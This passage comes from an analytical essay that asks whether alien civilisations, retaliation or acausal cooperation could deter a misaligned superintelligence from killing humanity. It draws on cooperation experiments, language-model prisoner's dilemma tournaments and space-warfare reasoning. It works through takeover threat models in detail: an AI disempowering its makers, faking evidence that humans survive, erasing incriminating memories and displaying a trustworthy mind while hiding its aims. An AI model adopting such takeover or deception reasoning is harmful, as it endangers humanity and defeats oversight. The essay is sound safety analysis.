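Cleaner fish also punish each other. In experiments published in 2010, Nichola Raihani, Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary used plates of food in place of clients, and removed the plate if a fish ate its preferred food. Males chased females that did this, and the females then did it less often. A male who defends a client is a third party to the bite, but he loses a meal if the client swims away. A civilisation that had wanted to trade with humans or study them might punish an AI for the same reason.

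Some animals punish their victims for resisting. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and if the owners throw the eggs out, the cowbirds may destroy the whole nest. So an animal that can punish others won't necessarily do so to protect the weak.

### When the cooperator is a machine

If people care less about exploitation when the victim is very different from them, distant civilisations might care little about what happens to humans. Experiments with machines give some idea of how much this difference matters.

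*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played for money with either an anonymous person or an AI that copied how people had played. Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021). In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second choose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

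| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken, where mutual defection is worst for both | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, after a kind act by the other player | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperator gains nothing | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, so mistrust cannot explain why they cooperated less with it. They did so mainly when they could gain by exploiting their partner. In the Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Participants in the Reciprocity game also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a human.

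Participants may have had a good excuse for exploiting the AI, because nobody was hurt if it lost points. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI's winnings would go to the institution it represented, and these participants still exploited it in the Trust game. But taking money from an institution is very different from harming something that can suffer.

The effect also depends on culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared 604 participants in the United States with 600 in Japan. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike and felt much the same about exploiting either.

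People's willingness to cooperate with an AI also depends on how it behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises, got as much cooperation as humans did. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), 60% to 80% of people cooperated over several trials with a partner that kept its commitments, whether it was a human or an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) also found high cooperation when 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could chat with it. Players in a repeated game can respond to bad treatment, but humans could not respond if a superintelligence treated them badly.

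Karpus and colleagues did not directly measure punishment, because they gave no bystander the chance to defend the AI. People who feel little guilt about exploiting a machine would probably not give up much to punish someone else for it. Distant civilisations may likewise have strong norms against exploitation but apply them only to their own kind, although the Japanese results show that this limit is not inevitable.

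### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

AI systems are a second source of evidence, because some of the powerful minds elsewhere may be artificial. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models played against each other and against simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. After each phase, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round and had instructions to get as many points as possible.

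The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns show how often each model went back to cooperating in the round after it exploited a cooperator.

| Chance of the match ending each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini stopped exploiting | Gemini stopped exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 33% | 20% |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 56% | 13% |
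| 75% | 96% | 2% | Never started | 0% |

Gemini behaved much as the deterrence argument assumes a selfish AI would. It mostly cooperated when its opponent would probably have a chance to retaliate, and almost always defected when the match was likely to end first. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative as retaliation became less likely. In the harshest tournament it soon died out, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. If selection among AIs elsewhere resembles that tournament, the survivors will be those that exploit others whenever retaliation is unlikely.

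Another tournament included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which went back to cooperating 65% of the time after exploiting a cooperator, compared with 32% for GPT-4o mini and 16% for Gemini. Claude also cooperated 63% of the time after its opponent had exploited it. So AIs from different companies can differ widely in how they treat cooperators, even when they are built for similar purposes.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that were small even for 2025. None of the programs cooperated unconditionally, so the models never faced a true CooperateBot. The models also couldn't punish a player for what it had done to someone else. The tournaments are some evidence that an AI will restrain itself if it expects retaliation, but no evidence that other AIs would punish it on humanity's behalf.

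### From one planet to many

Humans, chimpanzees and fish inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, so they are not independent samples of life in the universe. Earth has produced only one technological species.

Even so, a single case is some evidence. If only one technological species in a billion were disposed to punish exploitation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that ours is. But one case cannot distinguish well between moderate proportions. Humans would be only three times as likely to have the disposition if 90% of such species had it as if 30% did. The evidence may also be biased, because people who ask whether others would defend the weak are likely to come from a species that cares about doing so. An AI that considers the same evidence for selfish reasons has less cause to worry about this bias, because it would ask the question whatever its makers were like.

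In his 2017 paper on cooperation between distant agents, Oesterheld looks to evolution for clues about which values are common. Natural selection should operate wherever there is life, and social species on many planets will have to raise young, share work and deal with cheats. Values that help with these problems should be more common than values that depend on accidents of one species' history. Retaliation is a good candidate for a common value because animals as different as fish, birds and apes retaliate. Third-party punishment is a weaker candidate because the only clear example comes from humans.

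However, third-party punishment may help explain why humans, its clearest example, are also the only known technological species. Technology requires large numbers of strangers to work together, and third-party punishment may help make that possible. If so, most technological species will have something like it. If Guala is right that people mostly rely on gossip and exclusion, those species may instead tend to avoid cheats, which would make them reciprocators.

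Either disposition might disappear once a civilisation no longer needs it. Humans evolved in groups whose members depended on each other for food and defence. Members of a civilisation whose machines provide everything would not depend on each other in this way, and they may be able to edit their own motives. They might remove a taste for retribution if it led them into quarrels that used up their resources. But people have extended their concern to those who can do nothing for them, as laws against cruelty to animals show. Wealth can make kindness easier as well as less useful, and nobody knows which effect is stronger over millions of years.

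### If the powerful are themselves misaligned AIs

Any civilisations that an AI meets will probably be ones that became powerful enough to spread. If superintelligences usually escape their makers' control, most of these civilisations may be misaligned AIs that killed or dispossessed the species that built them. They would have little reason to punish another AI for doing the same.

Suppose 60% of the civilisations still run by their original species, or by AIs that share its values, would punish the killing of humans, and no misaligned AI would. If misaligned AIs run half of all powerful civilisations, 30% of the total would punish it. That share falls to 6% if they run nine in ten, and to 0.06% if they run 999 in 1,000.

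A misaligned AI's own existence makes this worse, because the AI knows that at least one species failed to control what it built. Suppose it had thought it equally likely that such failures happen to 10% or to 90% of civilisations. Its own case is nine times as likely if the figure is 90%, so its average estimate should rise from 50% to 82%. The expected share of punishers then falls from 30% to about 11%. Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest when an AI wants to kill its makers, which is when humanity most needs it, because that AI has evidence that many others wanted to do the same.

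Even 0.06% could be enough to deter the AI, because leaving Earth intact takes so little. If the AI sees a 10% chance of meeting another civilisation, a 46% chance that the civilisation would learn what happened and a 46% chance that it would be strong enough to respond, P is still about one in 80,000, far more than a billionth. But when punishers are this rare, the result depends on whether civilisations that want the opposite are even rarer. If one misaligned AI in 1,000 would attack an AI for leaving its makers alive, perhaps because those makers might build a rival, Q would be larger than P.

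A misaligned AI might also punish others for wrongs it commits itself. In Fehr and Fischbacher's comparison, 6 of the 15 bystanders who had defected in their own game still punished someone else for exploiting a cooperator. They spent about half as much on it as bystanders who had cooperated. But people have feelings about fairness, and an AI might have no equivalent.

A misaligned AI would not have much reason to shun another one out of prudence either. It would know from its own case that an AI can kill the helpless and still keep its bargains with those who can defend themselves.

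## Punishment through contact: observation, distance and proof

To punish the AI, a distant civilisation must learn that humans are dead, work out who killed them, and be able to take or withhold something the AI values, all of which are harder from far away.

### How the news would travel

Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would see the killing 2.5 million years after it happened. If the AI's ships had set out at once at 90% of the speed of light, they would by then have covered nine-tenths of the distance. The proportion is the same at any distance, so the AI would have a very large head start by the time anyone could respond.

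A crowded galaxy would shorten the delay but not remove it. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the lessons of nuclear deterrence to conflict between civilisations. He calculates that even a million civilisations spread evenly through the Milky Way would be about 200 light-years apart. An attack would then arrive at least 400 years after the event that prompted it, with 200 years for the light to travel and 200 or more for the ships. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. Korhonen argues that the target might have become dangerous in the meantime. A superintelligence would probably develop much faster than the civilisations he has in mind, so a punisher would know very little about what it would face.

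News of the killing will never reach most of the universe. The cosmic event horizon is the greatest distance that light leaving now can ever cross, and it exists only if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the deepest telescope images are already beyond it. A civilisation that set out for Earth only after seeing the killing would have to be within half that distance, which is an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, because the light must reach the civilisation before its response can travel back. The horizon also protects an AI that has spread for billions of years, since a punisher at one edge of its territory might never be able to reach the other.

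Light from the killing would at least arrive before the AI. Suppose another civilisation a billion light-years away starts expanding at the same time as the AI, both at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, the light would reach that civilisation's nearest ships about 30 million years before the AI did. The AI could not catch up with this light and alter it, so anyone who had been watching Earth could compare the AI's story with what they saw.

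### Working out what happened

Distant civilisations would have to be watching at the right time. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, and the AI might act within decades. A telescope that looked at Earth once every thousand years would probably miss the whole period. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) calculates that observers on a ship heading towards Earth at close enough to the speed of light would see 10,000 years of human history pass in less than a year. For them, the time from the first radio to the first superintelligence would last less than a week.

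Even with a clear view, distant observers might not be able to tell whether an AI had turned on humanity. They might see Earth's cities go dark and machines surround the Sun, but they might see the same thing if humans had moved into computers by choice, or had destroyed each other in a war that only their machines survived. It is easier to work out where the machines came from, because observers could trace ships spreading out from the Sun back to it.

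Observers can also misjudge the suspect's strength from appearances. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails at a modern seaside resort and concludes that nothing there could threaten his war galleon. A civilisation that underestimated the AI might similarly start a war it could not win.

### Attack and defence

In 2026 Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised an analysis of intergalactic war by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It imagines two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

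- **Lasers** could deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and they give no warning. But between Andromeda and the Milky Way, the attacker must aim using information that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else.
- **Projectiles** travelling at nearly the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. But one launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender only has to push it slightly off course.
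- **Invasion ships** must slow down when they arrive. The extract from Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that they have to carry their own braking fuel, which takes yet more fuel to accelerate. Their exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years as they slowed.

A defender's advantage increases with distance, and a careful defender would scatter its population and industry among billions of moving habitats. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, and that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

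If this is right, the AI is easiest to punish while it is confined to one planet, but at that stage nobody far away can know what it has done. By the time a punisher arrives, the AI may have scattered. A civilisation that valued retribution for its own sake might attack anyway, but it would have to accept a large loss.

The advantage may be smaller than Wiblin suggests. One objection raised online is that the most efficient large structures in space may be unable to dodge, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe would have to do without them. If that lowered the AI's output by 1%, the loss would be ten million times the billionth it would give up by leaving Earth intact. The AI would then have good reason to avoid making enemies, even if it expected to survive every attack. But sparing humans would prevent this loss only if the AI had no other enemies to prepare for.

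Two expanding civilisations would also meet first at their newest settlements, which have the least industry and the weakest defences. A punisher might take only those. Suppose the AI holds a million galaxies in a rough sphere and has a dozen neighbours. The outermost layer contains about 5% of its galaxies, so a neighbour that took the twelfth of that layer nearest to it would gain about 0.4% of the AI's territory. If the chance of this is 1%, the AI's expected loss is 0.004% of its territory, which is still 40,000 times what it would lose by leaving Earth intact. The advantage of defence therefore weakens deterrence mainly by making any attack less likely.

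### Refusing to trade

Refusing to deal with the AI is safer than fighting it, and a civilisation can refuse on weaker evidence. If the AI is innocent, refusing to trade with it only wastes an opportunity, while attacking it could start a needless war.

How much the AI would lose depends on what distant civilisations can usefully trade. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to create as much happiness as possible, which Andy wants, and in return Andy agrees to run computer copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl cannot easily tell whether Andy's computers are running those copies. If Andy cheats, Earl hears about it more than two million years later, having kept his side of the bargain all that time. The news might take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners.

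If trade over great distances hardly works with anyone, excluding the AI from it is a mild punishment. But a reputation for keeping promises is especially valuable where nobody can enforce a contract, and traders may want to know how a partner behaved when it could do as it liked. Neighbours also have more to offer each other than distant trading partners do. For example, a neighbouring civilisation that refused to agree on a border with the AI could force it to fortify that border for billions of years.

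### Keeping humans as evidence of restraint

In an argument posted online in 2026, one author develops this idea and thinks that even a misaligned superintelligence might preserve its makers to show other civilisations that it can plan for the long term and tolerate weaker agents. Killing humans would be irreversible and might mark it as a ruthless maximiser that nobody should trust. The author presents this as a possible reprieve for humanity, not a substitute for making AI safe.

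Keeping people alive is a convincing signal only if it takes a substantial share of the AI's resources. The author notes that it may take so little that it reveals nothing about the AI, just as a very rich philanthropist can buy a good reputation with a tiny share of their wealth. An AI that planned to betray its neighbours would also give up a billionth of its resources to gain their trust. If it expected the betrayal to bring in 1% more, it would give up as much as 1%, or about 200 million galaxies, to look trustworthy.

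A signal that takes little effort to send could still protect humans. If nearly every AI preserved its makers, an AI that had not would look alarming, even though preserving them would prove little. This works only if preservation is already common. If most powerful civilisations are misaligned AIs that killed their makers, an AI without living makers would look ordinary.

The most serious of the author's several objections is that a distant observer could not easily verify how humans were doing. The AI might force people to look happy, or kill them and fabricate the evidence. If other civilisations expected fakes, they would stop asking for evidence, and the AI would have no reason to provide any. The author admits having no strong answer, but suggests that an AI which really had preserved its makers would want to prove it and might welcome inspectors.

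Inspectors would make faking harder but not impossible. An AI that had kept genetic records and brain scans could recreate a population before visitors arrived. Only someone who had seen the original killing in the light from Earth could be sure these people were replacements.

Humans might also be too unimportant to affect bargaining between superintelligences. The author compares them to honey bees, which are useful to people but play no part in their diplomacy. Even when countries quarrel over animals, as Australia has with Japan over whaling, the animals' welfare may come second to other interests. Humans could benefit from being a minor issue, because so little is needed to keep them alive. But an AI that preserved them only as evidence would have no reason to give them a good life beyond what inspectors could check. The author accepts that people might survive in conditions they would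 not consider worth living in.

### If AIs can inspect each other's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might not need such indirect evidence. One AI could inspect another's mind to see whether it intends to keep an agreement. AIs might also redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent them. An AI's neighbours could then learn directly whatever they would otherwise have inferred from its treatment of humans.

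The 2026 argument's reply is that mutual inspection is dangerous between strangers. An AI that opened its mind would reveal its abilities and weaknesses, and a more advanced partner might display a trustworthy mind while hiding its real aims. The AI can instead offer living humans as evidence without exposing itself. This is a reasonable point about first contact, but it has less force against jointly building a third AI, since neither side would need to open its own mind. It also does not show that living humans are better evidence, because a more advanced AI could fake them too.

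Mind inspection removes a prudent neighbour's reason to care about humanity's fate, but it would give civilisations that cared about humans for their own sake the proof they would otherwise lack for punishing the AI. They could look for the AI's memory of what it had done, so its lies about Earth would fail. The AI might erase the memory, but a conspicuous gap could count against it almost as much.

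### Sending a warning in advance

The radio broadcast proposed in 2025 would give other civilisations some evidence before the AI could interfere. The message would ask them to favour AIs that treat their makers well, and warn them never to run or build anything described in a signal from Earth, in case a malicious AI had sent it. The proposer suggests using existing transmitters, such as those used to contact space probes, and aiming at groups of Sun-like stars in Andromeda. He expects any aliens near Earth to know about humanity already. More distant ones would have more time between receiving the warning and meeting the AI, and the AI would have to wait about five million years to find out whether anyone in Andromeda had replied.

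Critics objected to the energy needed and argued that nobody knows where to aim. A defender answered that a beam aimed at Andromeda would cover many stars at once, and that an advanced civilisation might have a receiver large enough to surround a star.

The broadcast could influence the AI without being received, as its defenders hope, but only if the AI thought that someone might receive it. A superintelligence could calculate the signal's strength better than its senders could, and if it found that no plausible receiver would detect the signal, the broadcast would not influence it. Observers might be able to tell from Earth's light alone that humans had disappeared, but if they received the message, they would also learn that humans had feared this and whom they had suspected. However, a civilisation with no existing interest in protecting humans would have little reason to do as strangers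 asked, especially if the strangers could no longer keep their side of the bargain.

### The dark forest version

*ASI Game Theory*, a short online essay, bases deterrence on fear of attack. It argues that if superintelligences tend to be hostile, one from Earth is unlikely to be the first. Older and stronger ones may destroy any AI whose hostile expansion they notice, so a rational AI should cooperate or stay at home.

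Fear of discovery gives the AI a reason to be quiet, but not necessarily to treat humans well. Humans send out radio signals and might build a rival AI that was even noisier, so an AI that wanted to hide could have an extra reason to get rid of them. A commenter pointed out that it could probably do this without attracting attention, since human wars and broadcasts already make so much noise.

Korhonen doubts that civilisations would attack each other merely out of fear. To escape punishment, an attacker must find all the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and not be struck by any capable witness. If each of these four conditions has a 95% chance of being met, the attacker still faces about a 19% risk of punishment. At 90% each, the risk is 34%.

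These figures would not deter an AI on Earth to the same extent. Its victims would be close by and mostly on one planet, so it could be nearly certain of the first three conditions, leaving only the witnesses to deter it. Korhonen argues that they would have reason to strike a proven aggressor, even though they would not attack a stranger. But they would also face most of the risks he describes, against an opponent that would have had centuries or more to prepare.

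He also suggests that advanced civilisations might create decoys that look like weak civilisations, to lure out and destroy aggressors. That would make an AI cautious about attacking aliens it had just discovered. It would be less worried about humans, whom it would know far better.

Philosophers disagree about whether more neighbours would make attacks more or less likely. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, warn that civilisations which cannot understand each other might fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks because it fears the other will. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest there are many others, and that something has been keeping them from attacking each other. This would support deterrence if they were held back by a fear of witnesses, but if they were held back by the strength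 of defence, the AI would be protected as well.

### How unseen witnesses change the decision

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies how much unseen third parties should affect a decision to attack. An agent that wants only to survive has found a neighbour and can attack it, collaborate with it, or do neither. Dam takes the option that would be best if nobody else intervened and calculates how likely intervention can be before some belief about the unseen parties would make another option better. If nothing limits what those parties might do, this threshold is always below 50%, unless the agent knows that every other option would destroy it.

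In one example, the neighbour is certain to keep attacking, which makes a strong case for striking back. The threshold is about 45% if the agent looks two turns past the first, 40% for six turns, and 4% for two hundred. An AI planning for billions of years might therefore not be able to rely on human weakness alone, even if it thought interference unlikely.

But Dam's results do not favour restraint, because unseen parties might reward an attack as well as punish it, or even make it safer by accident. In another example, attacking reveals the agent to a weak enemy, and a much stronger enemy then goes elsewhere because the weak one may destroy the agent first. The agent expects to survive about 4.9 of seven turns if it attacks and 2.0 if it does nothing. The AI still needs some reason to think that witnesses would object to killing humans.

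In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated encounters between two civilisations unsure about each other. Each civilisation's technology improved over time, which let it see and strike further. On its turn, it could attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack destroyed any weaker target within range. A civilisation scored −1 if it was destroyed. The researchers varied how much it gained or lost by attacking, with a loss representing moral reluctance.

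When attacking brought even a small gain, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilisation struck at almost every opportunity. Attacks were rare when they meant a loss. Kuusela and Roy then examined a strong civilisation that a weaker one might soon overtake.

| The strong civilisation | What it believed about the other | How often it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lost nothing by attacking | The other was the same | Always |
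| Lost 0.1 by attacking | The other was the same | Never |
| Lost 0.1 by attacking | 50% chance that the other lost nothing by attacking | Up to about 23% |

These results are for civilisations that reasoned about each other's reasoning. The last figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points.

A misaligned AI that felt no reluctance would resemble the civilisation in the first row, especially if it feared that humans might build a rival. But the simulation left out everything that might deter it. There were no witnesses, attacks took effect immediately, and the victim could not retaliate later. The study therefore shows how such an AI might behave if it were sure that nobody else would respond.

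### Enforcement close to home

Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that any system that relies on punishing wrongdoing across millions of light-years is bound to fail. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others.

Forethought proposes prevention instead. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay more powerful than anything else in the colony the probe founded. It would monitor industry and new AIs, and would not let any probe leave the colony without a copy of itself on board. Its rules would forbid colonists from seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It could also enforce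 contracts, which would solve Earl's problem with Andy.

The proposal has serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules might last forever, a fault shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every colony, and the surveillance would have to be extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a few narrow rules. Other civilisations might have rejected it for the same reasons.

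Nearby enforcement can influence even an AI that cares nothing for humans. *Defect or Cooperate* describes an AI that wants only paperclips and is one of ten equally powerful AIs on Earth. If it cooperates, it can expect a tenth of the available resources. If it tries to seize everything, the others may destroy it. If they have a 99% chance of succeeding, cooperation is worth almost ten times as much to it as defection, but at 90%, defection is slightly better. This threat lasts only until the AI can leave Earth, and the other AIs might not object to its killing humans.

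A nightwatchman, a machine hidden in the solar system by another civilisation, would avoid most of the difficulties of distance and could act before the AI had spread. Nobody has found one, but the AI could not easily rule one out during its takeover, with little time to search. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a nightwatchman would destroy it for killing humans would outweigh the billionth it would lose by leaving Earth intact. But a nightwatchman would deter the AI from killing humans only if the machine's rules protected them. A machine built only to stop dangerous AIs from spreading would stop this one whether or not it had spared humans.

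## Influence without contact: correlated decisions and acausal trade

A civilisation can use fleets, trade boycotts or hidden nightwatchmen to deter an AI only if it is within reach of the AI. If the universe is very large, nearly all civilisations are too far away. A distant civilisation could still influence the AI's choice if the AI's own conduct were evidence of what that civilisation does.

### Playing against a near-copy

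The argument that players who reason alike will choose alike is most convincing if you play the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of yourself in an identical room. You cannot influence your copy, but it will choose as you do, so you will get 2 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

A less perfect copy gives you a weaker reason. Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates if you do, and q the chance that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating gets you 2p points on average, and defecting gets you 1 + 2q, so you do better to cooperate if

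p − q > ½

If the other player makes the same choice as you 80% of the time, cooperating averages 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. At 70%, cooperating averages 1.4 and defecting 1.6.

Knowing too much about the other players can also remove the reason to cooperate. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld describes a game in which 20 similar people reply by post. Each can cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect. Before you post your reply, a postal worker whose forecasts are nearly always right tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You now learn almost nothing new about their choices from your own, so you may as well defect. Most of the others are defecting because they have heard similar forecasts.

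Players who had committed in advance to ignoring the forecast would have done better. Updateless decision theory has the same effect without a separate commitment. An AI that did not follow the theory might lose its reason to cooperate as it learned more about how other AIs decide.

### From one copy to a large universe

Superrationality rarely matters on Earth because people hardly ever deal with near-copies of themselves. Oesterheld applied it to a universe large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who reason in similar ways. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent promotes the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same, and some of those agents will be promoting its own values.

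An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, would count paperclips made a trillion light-years away as a gain, even though it cannot negotiate with the civilisation there. If it spends some of its resources on what distant agents want, it can expect more of them to make paperclips. An AI that cares only about its own surroundings has no such reason to spend resources on distant agents, because nobody beyond its reach can give it anything it wants.

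Your decision may be very weak evidence about what any one other agent will do. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents ignore superrationality, and that your cooperating makes each of the rest only one percentage point more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, you can still expect ten million more cooperators. He does not consider this a Pascal's wager, because a million independent draws from a box will almost certainly produce plenty of blue balls even if each draw has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one. The comparison fails if the small chance is instead the chance that the whole theory is correct, since the AI would then influence either a great many agents or none.

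### Helping those who cannot help back

Humans could do nothing for a superintelligence in return for being spared, but Oesterheld argues that cooperation based on correlation does not require the beneficiary to return the favour. In his "donation ladder", each player in a long line can either give $5 to the next player down or keep $2, and nobody can repay the player above. If the players reason alike and do not know their positions, each should give, because a player who gives can expect the player above to have given too.

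Oesterheld also imagines the leader of a civilisation that has discovered a far more primitive one. Her advisers want to destroy it and use its resources. Most civilisations conceal themselves, so she does not know how many are stronger than hers. He thinks she has good reason to ignore the advice if civilisations' decisions are correlated enough.

This resembles the earlier case of civilisations A, B and C, except that C no longer has to find out how B treated A. B's restraint is evidence of C's restraint even if C never hears about it, so it does not matter how long light takes to travel between them or whether anyone witnessed what B did. Faking restraint would also be pointless, because an AI that killed everyone and built a convincing replica of humanity could expect similar agents to fake their help too.

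If the players on the ladder know their positions, the first has no reason to give, so neither does anyone below her. The same is true of civilisations that know which of them is the strongest. Updateless players would still give, because they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions. An AI on Earth would not know its rank among all civilisations. But if there is a limit to how far technology can advance, an AI that had reached it could be confident that nobody was much stronger.

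A bigger problem for humans is that Oesterheld allows cooperators to exclude anyone who does not cooperate superrationally. Cooperators risk nothing by adopting this rule, because they know it will never exclude them. Few humans have heard of superrationality, and fewer act on it. The AI could therefore exclude humans as partners, and would spare them only if enough of its distant partners cared what happened to humans.

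### Why more civilisations may not help

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden uses c(i) for an agent's influence on civilisation i. If the agent takes some action, civilisation i takes its own equivalent action with probability c(i) and otherwise behaves independently. He uses v(i), which runs from 0 to 1, for the overlap between that civilisation's values and the agent's.

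The overlap matters because the AI's choice is evidence of how other agents will choose, both those that share its values and those that don't. An AI that wants paperclips gains if agents with other goals decide to help strangers, because some of that help will consist of paperclips, but it loses if other paperclip-makers decide the same, because they will make fewer paperclips.

Imagine a trillion agents, of whom one in a hundred wants paperclips. Each agent can either make one unit of what it wants or share by making three units of goods, with an equal part going to what each of the trillion agents wants. Each gift then includes 0.03 units of paperclips. The table shows how many extra paperclips the AI can expect if it keeps its resources or shares them.

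| Influence on agents who want paperclips | Influence on all others | If the AI keeps | If the AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 20 million | 30.3 million |
| 0.0002% | 0.0001% | 20,000 | 30,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 20 million | 15.5 million |
| 0.2% | 0.002% | 20 million | 1.2 million |

In the first row, 0.2% of the ten billion agents who want paperclips follow the AI's example. If the AI keeps its resources, these 20 million agents make one unit of paperclips each. If it shares, they share too, along with 990 million others, and the 1.01 billion gifts include 30.3 million units of paperclips. In the second row, every influence is a thousand times weaker, so both totals fall by the same proportion and sharing is still better.

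In this example, the AI does better by sharing if its influence on agents with other values is more than about a third of its influence on agents who want paperclips. A thousand times as many agents would multiply both totals by a thousand, so the comparison would not change.

For correlated decisions, the number of civilisations matters only until the AI's own output is negligible compared with everyone else's. After that, even infinitely many civilisations would give the AI no reason to share if its influence on those with different values were relatively too weak. Punishment by contact is different because every additional civilisation within reach makes a meeting more likely.

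The more valuable the AI's gift is to agents with other values, the less influence it needs over them. If sharing produces 100 times what the AI gives up, and few agents want what the AI wants, its influence on agents with other values need only be about a hundredth of its influence on those with the same values. Leaving Earth intact takes about a billionth of the AI's resources. This would produce 100 times what the AI gives up if its distant partners, on average, valued it as much as having a ten-millionth of those resources spent on their own aims. But a partner that wanted only staples would not value human survival at all, and another might prefer humans to disappear.

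Finnveden applies his model to humans. Let f be the average overlap between our values and those of other civilisations, and r our average influence on civilisations that do not share our values, divided by our influence on those that do. ECL then multiplies the importance of helping a random civilisation by

1 + r × (1 − f)/f

He guesses that f is 18% and r is one third, which gives about 2.5. He has little faith in these numbers and suspects that more thought would produce an answer between 1.5 and 10. He leaves misaligned AIs out of the calculation because he assumes our choices are not correlated with theirs.

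### Which agents choose as the AI does?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks that agents may well be much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the last row of the table is the realistic one. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences.

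Agents with different values might still be making the same choice at a more general level. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, suggests that each could commit to promoting the combined values of all participants. The hope is that this commitment would occur naturally to many kinds of agent, all in fairly similar positions when they considered it. One commenter thought a great deal depended on this assumption and was not convinced by it.

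The agents most like an AI with humans at its mercy are other AIs that have just defeated their own makers. If its decision to spare humans is evidence only that those AIs will spare their makers too, it gains nothing it wants. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, gets no more of them when distant aliens survive. It gains only if its decision is also evidence that the other AIs will follow a broader policy, such as giving other agents whatever those agents value highly and is easy to provide.

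The AI need not describe its choice so broadly. As Oesterheld points out, an agent that does something for a particular reason learns nothing from that about agents who do not care about the reason. He compares the difficulty to that of applying Kant's rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow, since people can describe the same act by many principles. He expects a full theory of reasoning to settle which decisions are correlated, but nobody has one yet.

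Misaligned AIs could also cooperate among themselves without protecting anybody weak. One that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could each make some of what the other wants. But suppose that a tenth of the participants are civilisations still run by the species that founded them, and that every participant divides its resources equally among the values of all. If the AI on Earth joined, it would devote a tenth of its resources to those civilisations' values, which is 100 million times what it would need to leave Earth intact. The arrangement could then protect humanity if those civilisations cared even slightly about humans.

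### An AI that considers only effects

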